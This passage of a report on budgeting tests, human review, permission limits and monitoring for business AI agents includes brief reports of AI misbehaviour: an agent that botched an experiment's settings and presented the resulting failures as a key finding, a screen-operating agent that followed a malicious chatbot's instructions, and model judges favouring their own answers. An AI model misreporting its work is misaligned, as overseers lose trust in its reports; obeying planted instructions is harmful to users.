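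Driverless cars have the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far they would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

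Claims about less serious events take less driving to test because those events are more common. Showing that the cars cause no more reported injuries than human drivers would take only about 3.9 million miles. But a low injury rate doesn't establish a low death rate, because injuries and deaths can have different causes. Similarly, a firm can't infer how often a refund agent will start a chain of false payments from its small mistakes.

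Few business agents need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, but most firms can't afford to verify even one in a million. Showing that the refund agent starts such a chain less than once in a million runs would take three million clean runs, which would cost $5.5 million in model fees alone.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A firm that can't show that a disaster is rare can often make it impossible or much smaller. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, recommends designing systems so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that engineers can't determine accurately. One such quantity is how often an AI model will misjudge an unusual refund. It is much easier to check whether the payment system accepts a refund larger than the original purchase.

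Suppose the refund firm places a small conventional program between the agent and the payment system. The program pays only if the order exists, the firm hasn't already refunded it and the amount is no more than the purchase price. These three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, so an engineer can test every one. The program could also enforce the hourly cap of $5,000. The agent may still approve a false claim for a $90 vase, but it can't refund the same vase twice.

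For a program this small, the firm may even be able to prove mathematically that no sequence of requests can exceed the limits. A proof covers every possible input, including ones no tester would think of. But it covers only the properties the engineers wrote down, and the limits hold only if the agent has no other way to send money. It also can't show whether a customer's vase was really broken, because that isn't a property of the program.

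Adding a second AI model as a checker usually gives weaker protection. If the agent makes a mistake in 1% of refunds and the checker misses 1% of mistakes, the combined failure rate is 0.01% only if the checker's miss rate holds for the mistakes this agent actually makes. It may be higher for those mistakes, because both models may misread the same ambiguous policy. If the checker misses 30% of them, the failure rate is 0.3%. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to running separately written versions of a program side by side, a method that depends on the versions failing independently.

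### Collecting evidence during release

Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software goes into operation. A firm can instead release its agent in stages and count failures along the way. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to full use.

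At first, the refund firm could have a clerk approve every refund, and each $1 review would also score the run. After three weeks, the firm would have results for 3,000 real refunds for $3,000 in wages, compared with $65,520 for the same number of test runs with expert scoring. If the clerk found no mistakes and missed none, the results would support a claim that the error rate is under 0.1%. The requests would also come from real customers, although a faulty product could still produce a batch of similar requests.

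The firm could then let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 without approval and raise the limit as error-free refunds accumulate. Someone would still need to check a random sample of these payments, because customers rarely report overpayments, and only the checked refunds would count towards the reliability claim.

Frequent changes to the agent limit what the firm can show even this way. With 52,000 refunds and twenty changes a year, the agent handles about 2,600 refunds between changes. Even if a clerk checks them all and finds no mistakes, the firm can claim only that the failure rate is below about 0.12%. To claim a rate below 0.01%, it would have to leave the agent unchanged for 30 weeks, or argue that its changes were too small to affect the earlier results.

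## Raising the effort with the stakes and the agent's autonomy

Industries in which software can kill people assign each program an assurance level based on what would happen if it failed. The level determines how much verification the program requires. A firm can use the same reasoning to choose the failure rate that its agent's tests must rule out.

### Five levels for aircraft software

Aviation authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada mainly use a document called DO-178C to approve airliner software. Engineers identify the worst effect a program's failure could have on the aircraft, and that effect determines the program's level. The level sets how many objectives the developer must meet, such as showing that tests cover every requirement. Some objectives require independence, meaning someone other than the author must check the work.

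| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every statement, decision and condition |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
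| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or inconvenience | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The small payment program described earlier, which pays a refund only if three conditions hold, illustrates the last column. If paying is all the program does, testing one valid refund runs every statement, which is enough for Level C. Level B also needs a test in which the program does not pay. Level A needs four tests, one valid refund and three that each break a single condition, to show that every condition can change the result by itself. With ten conditions, Level B would still need two tests, but Level A would need at least eleven.

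There is little public evidence on how much each level adds to the cost. No published study appears to compare similar programs built to different levels, and most estimates come from firms that sell certification advice or tools. The number of objectives is a poor guide to cost. Going from Level B to Level A adds only two objectives, but one of them is the condition-by-condition testing just described, and twelve more objectives need an independent check. Going from Level D to Level C adds 36, because developers must also verify the detailed design and the code.

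Code coverage is of little use for an agent. A single run may exercise every line of the refund agent's ordinary code, but the decision to pay comes from an AI model whose behaviour those lines don't determine. Grading the parts separately is more useful. An aircraft has no overall software level. Its entertainment system can have a lower level than its flight controls if engineers show that it can't disturb them. The refund firm could likewise test the step that sends money more heavily than the step that drafts the reply.

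### Industrial equipment and cars

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels, each with a numerical limit on dangerous failures. For equipment in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and the highest fewer than one per 100 million hours. The limits apply to the whole safety function, including its hardware. For software, the standard recommends stricter development and testing techniques at each higher level but doesn't require a measured failure rate.

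Under the car industry's ISO 26262, engineers rate how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and whether the driver could avoid the harm. The worst combination gives the highest level, D. If about 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, the level drops to C, and if about 99% could, it drops to B. A person who approves an agent's actions has a similar role to the driver.

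The ratings depend on assumptions that can be wrong. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Two crews were unable to, and 346 people died when their planes crashed.

### Whether required work makes software safe

The usual objection to assurance levels is that a developer can meet all 71 objectives and still not know how often the software will fail. The chip surveys weakly support this objection, since following a safety standard made no clear difference to escaped faults.

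The defenders' best reply is that nobody can measure the failure rate of the most critical software either, because the testing would take too long. Regulators therefore require work that tends to find faults, and they require more of it where faults would do more harm. That is a reasonable way to distribute effort even when the failure rate is unknown.

The reply is weaker for most business agents, because a firm can test directly for a failure rate of 1% or 0.1%. It should run those tests and, for what they can't measure, require procedures such as having a second engineer check the limits in the payment system.

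### Calculating a tolerable failure rate

To find the rate its tests should rule out, a firm can start from the largest yearly loss it is willing to accept:

tolerable failure rate = tolerable yearly loss / (runs a year × loss per failure × share of failures that review misses)

Suppose a furniture shop's agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year, a failure costs the shop $500 on average, and the shop can accept $50,000 a year in losses. Without human review, every failure takes effect, so the share missed is 1 and the tolerable failure rate is $50,000 / (100,000 × $500), or 0.1%. If clerks review every refund and catch 90% of failures, the share missed falls to 0.1 and the tolerable failure rate rises to 1%.

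Removing the clerks therefore requires ten times as much evidence, which by the rule of three means about 3,000 clean runs instead of 300. At the earlier price of $21.84 a run, including expert scoring, a round of testing costs about $65,500 instead of $6,600. A manager who compares the clerks' wages only with the agent's model fees will overlook this extra testing cost.

The $500 is the shop's own loss. If a wrong decision also costs the customer $500, counting everyone's losses halves the tolerable rate to 0.05% and doubles the number of runs.

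A tolerable loss is an upper limit, so the shop may still gain from more testing after the agent meets it. If another $5,000 of testing would prevent $20,000 of losses, the marginal rule justifies it. If the agent's losses exceed the limit and further tests would cost more than they save, the shop can keep the reviewers, reduce what the agent is allowed to do or decide not to release it.

The reviewers' catch rate needs evidence too. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, because few rejections or very fast answers may mean they approve everything without looking. But a good agent also gets few rejections. If it fails in 1% of runs, a reviewer who catches 90% of the failures rejects only nine runs in a thousand, and is hard to tell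 apart from one who rejects almost none.

The shop can measure the clerks' catch rate by adding deliberate mistakes to their queue and blocking those payments. If the clerks catch 45 out of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 79% and 96%. At 79%, the agent's tolerable failure rate would be about 0.48%, and the shop would need 630 clean runs instead of 300. The shop should repeat the check as the agent improves, since people pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right.

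### Longer tasks cost more per run

The number of clean runs needed depends on the target failure rate, not on the length of each run. An agent that takes five steps to handle a refund and one that takes fifty to settle a supplier dispute each need 3,000 clean runs to support a failure rate under 0.1%. If each longer run costs ten times as much in fees and scoring, 3,000 of them cost about $655,000 instead of $65,500.

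Longer tasks are also harder to get right. To keep failures to 0.1% of runs, an agent that can't repair its own mistakes needs an error rate of about 0.02% per step on a five-step task and about 0.002% per step on a fifty-step task.

Combining tasks into longer runs doesn't necessarily change the tolerable failure rate. If one long run replaces ten short ones, the shop has 10,000 runs a year instead of 100,000. If each failure then costs $5,000 instead of $500, the tolerable rate stays at 0.1%. It has to be lower only if a failure in a long run does more than ten times as much damage as one in a short run, for example because the agent acts on an early mistake several times before anyone notices it.

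### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. For agents, it adopts a newer scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels describe the user's role:

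- **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator.** The user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- **Approver.** The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
- **Observer.** The user can watch the agent and switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene.

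Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can ask for approval before every action, and a simple one can run unattended if its only tool is a calculator. A firm can therefore change how much testing it needs by changing the level of autonomy, without changing the model.

In the formula, the agent's autonomy determines the share of failures that review misses. Suppose clerks at the furniture shop must approve only the riskiest fifth of requests, which contain 70% of the agent's failures. If the clerks catch 90% of those, review stops 63% of all failures and misses the other 37%.

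| Clerks' role | Share of failures missed | Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every refund | 10% | 1% | 300 |
| Approve the riskiest fifth | 37% | 0.27% | 1,110 |
| Only observe | 100% | 0.1% | 3,000 |

The middle row depends on picking the right fifth. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, because an agent may not know which of its actions are consequential. Fixed rules in the payment system, such as sending every refund over a certain sum to a clerk, avoid relying on the agent's judgement. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent that can do something harmful after one quick approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

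Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate. To set the level, testers would first run the agent without help, then add more user involvement in each round until its success rate reached a chosen threshold. This could take five rounds. The result depends heavily on the threshold, and the researchers give no value for it, but testers can calculate one with the formula. The furniture shop's agent would have to succeed in at least 99.9% of runs to operate without review. The procedure also measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much its developers designed it to ask for.

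Level numbers are easy to confuse across scales. In the 2023 *Levels of AGI* scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), level 2 is "AI as a consultant", and the AI acts only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant at level 3, and the agent takes the initiative. A buyer whose vendor describes an agent as "level 3" should therefore ask which scale the vendor means.

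A single autonomy level also leaves out what the agent can do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a scale that runs from agents that only observe to agents that can delegate work to others, and treats permission for an action separately. An unattended agent that summarises meetings may need fewer tests than a closely supervised one that can close bank accounts.

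### What European law requires at higher risk

The European Union's AI Act also grades AI systems, but mainly by their use. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring loan applicants. An agent that only handles refunds would probably not be high-risk, but it probably would be if the shop also let it decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

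For high-risk systems, Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider has set in advance to suit the system's purpose. Article 14 requires human oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. None of these articles specifies a failure rate or a number of test runs, so a provider has to work out and defend its own. A calculation like the furniture shop's could help if it counts harm to the people affected as well as the provider's losses.

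The European Union amended the Act in July 2026. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves those three articles unchanged, but changes when and to whom they apply:

- High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI in regulated products such as machinery has until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.
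- The Commission can limit some requirements for AI in regulated products where other EU law already gives at least the same protection.
- Software that only provides convenience, automation or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- Small and mid-sized providers can use simpler paperwork and scale their quality procedures to their size, but must still meet the "degree of rigour" that compliance requires.

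The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mostly bought time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The delay gives a firm setting a budget more time to collect evidence, but not much more certainty about how much will be enough.

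### Singapore's framework and the firms that use it

Singapore's framework is specific to agents. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA separates factors that make a failure worse, such as access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to undo, from factors that make it more likely, such as autonomy, complex tasks and contact with untrusted websites. The first group corresponds to the loss per failure in the formula, and the second to the failure rate.

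When risk is higher, IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible or high-stakes actions. It also recommends releasing in stages, reviewing major changes more fully than minor ones, and testing repeatedly on varied data to find rare but harmful behaviour. Like the AI Act, IMDA's framework doesn't specify how many tests to run.

In one of its case studies, Dayos, which sells business automation software, sorted internal IT requests into tiers. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it.

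| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Repairing failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

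Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no failure rates, so the case shows that the tiers are workable, not that they are safe. Its rating of access requests as fully reversible is also questionable. Dayos chose that rating because an engineer can correct an error later. If the agent grants access to an impostor and an audit catches it two weeks later, the engineer can withdraw the access but can't retrieve any files the impostor has copied.

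The drug company MSD sorts its AI agents into five levels of agency, taking into account permissions, data and human oversight. Agents at low levels get a light review, while those at high levels may need testing and a review by the company's system architects. MSD is also building software that enforces its rules while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until that software is ready.

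### Actions that can't be undone

Making an action reversible reduces the loss from each failure, so the agent needs less testing. Suppose an agent deletes 100,000 dormant customer accounts a year, and each wrong deletion costs $500. If the firm can tolerate losing $50,000 a year, the agent may fail in 0.1% of runs. Now suppose the firm keeps each deleted account for 30 days, 90% of the customers affected by a wrong deletion complain in time, and restoring an account costs $20. The average loss per wrong deletion falls to $68 (10% of $500 plus 90% of $20). The tolerable failure rate rises to about 0.74%, so the firm needs 408 test runs without a failure instead of 3,000.

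The waiting period helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Customers rarely report overpayments, so holding payments for a day would achieve little unless a clerk checked some of them during that day.

A waiting period doesn't help with some actions. A shop can delay an email to a customer, but can't recall it once the customer has read it. A firm has to review such actions beforehand, test the agent enough to justify risking the full loss from each failure, or not let the agent take them. When a single failure could bankrupt the firm, average yearly loss is the wrong measure, and the firm should block the action outright.

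### When every copy fails at once

Twenty copies of an agent can easily make the same new mistake on the same morning, which twenty shop clerks are unlikely to do, because the copies share a model, a prompt and tools. A faulty update can affect them all, and a criminal who finds a trick that works once can repeat it until someone stops the agent.

The furniture shop handles about 274 requests a day. If a bad update made every run fail for one day, the shop would lose $137,000, nearly three times its tolerable loss for the year. If it expects this once in five years, the average cost is $27,400 a year, which leaves $22,600 of the tolerable loss for ordinary failures. The tolerable rate for those falls from 0.1% to 0.045%, and the shop needs about 6,600 clean runs.

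An automatic stop would be a better use of money. If a program halts the agent within an hour of an unusual rise in refunds, the same update costs about $5,700, or $1,140 a year on average. The shop then needs only about 3,100 clean runs, which saves roughly $78,000 per round of testing. The shop could also release each update to 1% of customers first. Both measures depend on noticing the failure quickly, so they do little against mistakes that look like normal refunds.

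Agents that pass work to one another can also spread a mistake. IMDA gives the example of a false stock figure that makes later orders in a supply chain far too large or too small. Testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal how the mistake spreads, so the firm has to run some of its tests on all the agents working together.

### Limiting permissions instead of testing

The cheapest way to meet a strict target is often to reduce what the agent can do. Suppose 40,000 of the furniture shop's yearly requests are for small refunds, where a failure costs $50, and 60,000 are for large ones, where a failure costs $800. The average is still $500. The shop lets the agent pay small refunds alone, requires a clerk's approval for large ones, and splits its $50,000 tolerable loss equally between the two groups.

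| Requests | Loss per failure | Share missed | Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 small | $50 | 100% | 1.25% | 240 |
| 60,000 large | $800 | 10% | 0.52% | 576 |

With the limit, the shop needs 816 clean runs instead of 3,000, which saves about $48,000 per round of testing. The clerks' reviews, at $1 each, cost $60,000 a year. The limit therefore saves money overall only if the shop changes the agent often enough to test it at least twice a year.

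Limits that don't need a clerk to enforce them cost even less. Terminal 3, a data company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of personnel caps the total the agent may transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and the system blocks anything above that. The agent also never sees salaries or bank details, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them. Both protections work regardless of how often the agent makes mistakes.

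The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed used similar limits. Some gave an agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Others made it work in an isolated copy and checked its changes against fixed rules before they reached live systems. Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a set sequence of tasks. The only team that let an agent explore freely did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

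A limit can replace testing only if it is outside the agent's control. An agent may fail to follow a prompt instruction not to pay more than $50, but a payment system that rejects larger sums will still stop the payment. Engineers still have to test the limit, but this takes a few attempts at forbidden actions rather than thousands of runs.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to limit, because they can do almost anything a person could do with the same browser. In trials by Google and Singaporean agencies, such an agent sometimes opened web addresses that a malicious chatbot told it to visit. A list of permitted sites would block most of those visits, but it would also stop the agent from using any legitimate site not on the list.

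Limits also do little when the harm comes from what the agent says. A medical advice agent with no access to other systems can still recommend the wrong dose. The only ways to make that less likely are to improve the agent, test its advice or have a clinician check it.

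## Dividing the money between tests, human review and monitoring

Tests, human review and monitoring find different failures at different times, and their costs grow for different reasons.

| Check | What it finds best | When | What makes it cost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Failures somebody thought to test for, including old ones that return after a change | Before release | More releases, stricter reliability claims |
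| Human review | Mistakes a person can see in a single output | Before the action takes effect | More runs to review |
| Monitoring | New kinds of request, gradual changes in behaviour | After the action takes effect | More traffic, or a larger sample |

A firm can partly replace one kind of check with another, so it should compare their prices before deciding how much of each to buy.

### Reviewing every run or testing more

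The furniture shop's agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year. Suppose claims for damaged furniture are slow to check because a clerk has to look at photographs and the order history. A review takes nine minutes and costs $3, so reviewing every request would cost $300,000 a year.

If clerks catch 90% of failures, the shop needs 300 clean test runs per release instead of 3,000. At roughly $22 a run, including expert scoring, the extra 2,700 runs needed without clerks cost about $59,000 per release. Review costs $300,000 a year, so it is cheaper than the extra testing only if the shop releases more than about five new versions a year.

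This assumes that the agent is good enough to pass either test. An agent that fails in 0.5% of runs meets the 1% limit with review but not the 0.1% limit without it. More testing can't change that, so the shop would have to keep its clerks until it built a better agent.

The break-even number of releases is:

*rL* / (3*ckt*)

Here *r* is the cost of reviewing one run, *L* the yearly loss the shop can tolerate, *c* the loss per failure, *k* the share of failures that reviewers catch and *t* the cost of one test run. The number of requests isn't in the formula because doubling it doubles the cost of review but also halves the tolerable failure rate, which doubles the test runs. That changes if the tolerable loss grows with the business, as the last row of this table shows.

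| Assumption changed | Review per year | Extra testing per release | Break-even releases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $59,000 | 5 |
| A review costs $1 | $100,000 | $59,000 | 1.7 |
| A program scores the test runs, so each costs $1.84 | $300,000 | $5,000 | 60 |
| Reviewers catch only 50% of failures | $300,000 | $33,000 | 9 |
| A failure costs $5,000 | $300,000 | $590,000 | 0.5 |
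| Ten times the requests and ten times the tolerable loss | $3,000,000 | $59,000 | 51 |

The cost of scoring test runs matters most in dividing the money. A firm should usually pay for tests if a program can check the results reliably, but consider human review more seriously if an expert has to score every run.

Reviewing some of the requests is often cheaper than reviewing all or none. If clerks review only the riskiest fifth, which contain 70% of the failures, the shop pays $60,000 a year for review and needs 1,110 clean runs per release. The table shows the combined cost of review and testing for a year.

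| Releases per year | Review everything | Review the riskiest fifth | Review nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $307,000 | $84,000 | $66,000 |
| 5 | $333,000 | $181,000 | $328,000 |
| 10 | $366,000 | $302,000 | $655,000 |
| 20 | $431,000 | $545,000 | $1,310,000 |

On these figures, partial review is cheapest for two to thirteen releases a year. A shop that releases more often could also combine several changes into one release. Grouping twenty changes into five releases would cut test rounds by three quarters, but engineers would find it harder to tell which change had caused a new failure.

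### Business cases that leave out the reviewers

Many firms keep more human review than they planned to pay for. Bain & Company surveyed 951 companies in 2026 and found that only 7% ran fully autonomous agents in live use. Another 38% required human approval, and 32% let agents work within limits and passed the exceptions to a person. Bain warns that a finance director who approved an agent based on the economics of full automation will see different financial results if a large share of decisions still goes to human reviewers.

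Suppose the furniture shop spent $500,000 a year handling refunds by hand, and the agent's model fees are $40,000 a year. If the shop plans for full automation, it will expect to save $460,000. If clerks still approve every refund, it saves $160,000. If they approve a fifth of them, it saves $400,000.

Savings often fell short of targets in Bain's published figures, though the figures don't show how many business cases made this mistake. While 37% of companies had aimed to cut costs by 11% to 20%, nearly 40% of those that measured the result had saved 10% or less. Half of the companies that met their targets let agents work without approval, at least within limits and with exceptions, compared with 38% of those that missed. This doesn't show that removing approval produces savings, since better agents could both save more money and be safer to run without approval.

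Oliver Wyman's *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?* reports that 70% of the chief information officers surveyed required human approval at each step. That survey and the one that found 38% asked different people different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but neither supports a budget without human reviewers.

Pilots can add to the error by making an agent look more reliable than it will be when it runs unattended. The SiliconANGLE guest column *Agentic workloads break assumptions about software testing. Here's how to cope* (2026) points out that people who use an agent interactively read each answer, notice the bad ones and try again. Nobody records these corrections, and the agent won't have them when it runs 400 times overnight. The column recommends listing everything the person did during the pilot and deciding which check will replace each task.

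### How well reviewers catch mistakes

The 90% catch rate is an assumption, and recent experiments suggest that it is optimistic for mistakes that look like good work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed them. Participants readily noticed the defects that failed the checks but often missed those that passed, because they ran only generic checks or misread evidence of the defect. They felt highly confident even when they missed a defect.

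This makes human review less valuable to a firm that reviews what its tests have already passed. Suppose clerks catch 90% of obvious mistakes and 40% of subtle ones. If testing removes enough obvious mistakes that 80% of the rest are subtle, the clerks catch only half of the mistakes that reach them. The shop would then need nine releases a year, instead of five, for full review to pay for itself.

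Better displays may not make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a standard list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A firm that measured only speed or reviewers' confidence would have judged the display a success.

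The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If rejecting a refund means filling in a form and approving it takes one click, clerks will probably approve too many refunds.

Reviewers also check less after a run of good results. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described starting carefully, then handing the work over once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. Reviewing 100,000 refunds at nine minutes each would occupy about eight full-time clerks for a year. If the agent fails in 1% of runs, each clerk reviews a failed run about every two working days. If it fails in 0.1%, each clerk reviews one about once a month and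 sees nothing in between to prompt a closer look.

One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, while AI explanations sometimes increased it. But if this step added three minutes to each review, the shop would pay another $100,000 a year. The shop could use it only for expensive claims, or for a sample, to measure how often the clerks' decisions differ from the agent's.

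These studies are small or cover work unlike refunds, and none gives a catch rate that a firm could use in its budget. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work on long tasks. A firm therefore has to measure how many mistakes its own reviewers catch. Some of the mistakes it plants in their queue for this test should be subtle, such as a valid claim for the wrong item.

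### Using AI models as judges

A model judge can score every run for much less than a person can, but the firm first needs to know which failures the judge misses. Experts should score a sample of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the firm should then count the judge's missed failures and false alarms separately.

Suppose experts score 200 runs and find 20 failures. The judge flags 15 of those and wrongly flags 9 of the 180 good runs, so it agrees with the experts 93% of the time, only three percentage points more than a judge that passed everything. The share of failures caught is a more useful measure. This judge caught 75%, but with only 20 failures in the sample, the true share could be anywhere from 53% to 89%. Adding known failures to the sample would narrow that range for less money than adding random runs, because most random runs are fine.

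The firm has to repeat this comparison. Anthropic recommends frequently calibrating model judges against human experts. It gives the example of Descript, a video-editing software company, which moved from manual scoring to model judges but still has people check the judges periodically.

Judges also have biases that affect what they approve. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models answer medical questions and rank the answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than other judges ranked it. They were ranking the same answer, so its quality can't explain the gap. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, and removing the scoring guide didn't weaken it.

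*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges also favoured models from their own family, so choosing a judge from another supplier should help. But some of those studies found that judges favoured any model that behaved like them, and the leading models may be similar enough to trigger that preference even across suppliers.

Using several model judges cancels out their individual quirks but not the biases they share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how models and people rated the wordiness of the same answers. The correlation between rating and answer length was 0.87 for the models and 0.44 for the people. Three model judges that agree a refund explanation is fine may therefore all have missed the same problem.

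These biases matter most when a firm uses a judge to decide whether an agent can replace its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. If a shop's judge is the same model as its agent, the judge may overrate the agent's replies relative to the clerks', and the shop could replace its clerks with an agent that does the job worse.

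A judge also needs to see how the agent did the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in the previous round of these tests. Astra set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then reported this as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the report would have had little reason to doubt the finding.

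### Sending the right cases to experts

The most economical use of a judge is often to choose which runs a person should see. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, studied this problem for AI-generated mathematical proofs, where experts have little time and most candidates are wrong. They wanted a filter that rejects as many invalid proofs as possible while discarding very few valid ones. If a share *p* of candidates is valid, and the filter rejects a share *r* of the invalid ones and wrongly rejects a share *m* of the valid ones, the number of expert reviews per valid proof found is:

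1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *m*)]

A common way to filter proofs is to ask a model for its verdict many times and count the votes. Nie and colleagues found that extra votes soon stopped helping. Their method, OSVerify, first searches the proof piece by piece for possible errors, then checks whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Checking a suspected error is easier than judging the whole proof at once.

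The table shows the formula applied to their results for one model on competition problems, assuming that one candidate in ten is valid. The filter rejects at most 5% of valid proofs.

| Filter | Invalid proofs rejected | Expert reviews per valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 |
| Voting | 38% | 6.8 |
| OSVerify | 70% | 3.8 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained checker | 90% | 2.0 |

Across all the tests, OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer invalid proofs than voting did, and 57% fewer when it used the trained checker. The researchers set the thresholds using problems with known answers, so a firm would need its own expert-scored runs to set thresholds the same way.

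Refunds are the opposite case, because most are fine and the firm is looking for the rare bad one. Suppose the furniture shop's agent fails in 1% of runs, and a judge flags 90% of the failures along with 5% of the good runs. Clerks then review 5,850 requests a year instead of 100,000, at a cost of about $17,600. If they catch 90% of the failures they see, the shop stops 81% of all failures, compared with 90% under full review. It saves about $282,000 on review, before the judge's fees, and loses another $45,000 on bad refunds. The saving outweighs the extra loss, but the yearly loss from bad refunds rises to $95,000, above the $50,000 the shop can tolerate. To stay within that limit, the shop would need the agent's failure rate to fall to about 0.5%.

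The shop also has to check some of the refunds the judge doesn't flag. A guide on hamel.dev, a website about testing AI products, recommends combining targeted review with review of a random sample, as some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed do. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged refunds would cost the shop $3,000 and should turn up about one failure. If it turned up five, the judge would be missing far more failures than the shop had assumed.

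### How much live behaviour to monitor

Random checks also show when an agent has started to fail in a new way. If the shop checks one paid refund in 14, an average of about 14 bad refunds will go out before one appears in the sample. This average is the same for common and rare faults, because a rare fault takes longer to find but produces fewer bad refunds each day.

Suppose the shop has stopped reviewing refunds in advance, and three new kinds of fault appear each year. The table assumes that the checker recognises every bad refund and that engineers fix the fault at once.

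| Refunds checked per day | Yearly cost of checking | Loss per fault before discovery | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5,500 | $27,400 | $87,700 |
| 20 | $21,900 | $6,900 | $42,500 |
| 100 | $109,500 | $1,400 | $113,600 |

Checking about 20 a day is best. If traffic grew tenfold, the same calculation would give only about 60 a day, because the best number of checks grows with the square root of the traffic.

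Changes outside the firm can cause such faults, so monitoring is worthwhile even when the firm has not changed the agent. Forrester's *please test your ai agents like at all* notes that firms often rerun a fixed set of tests only after a noteworthy change. These firms would miss a supplier's unannounced update, or a new type of claim that customers have learned about online.

### What to retest after a change

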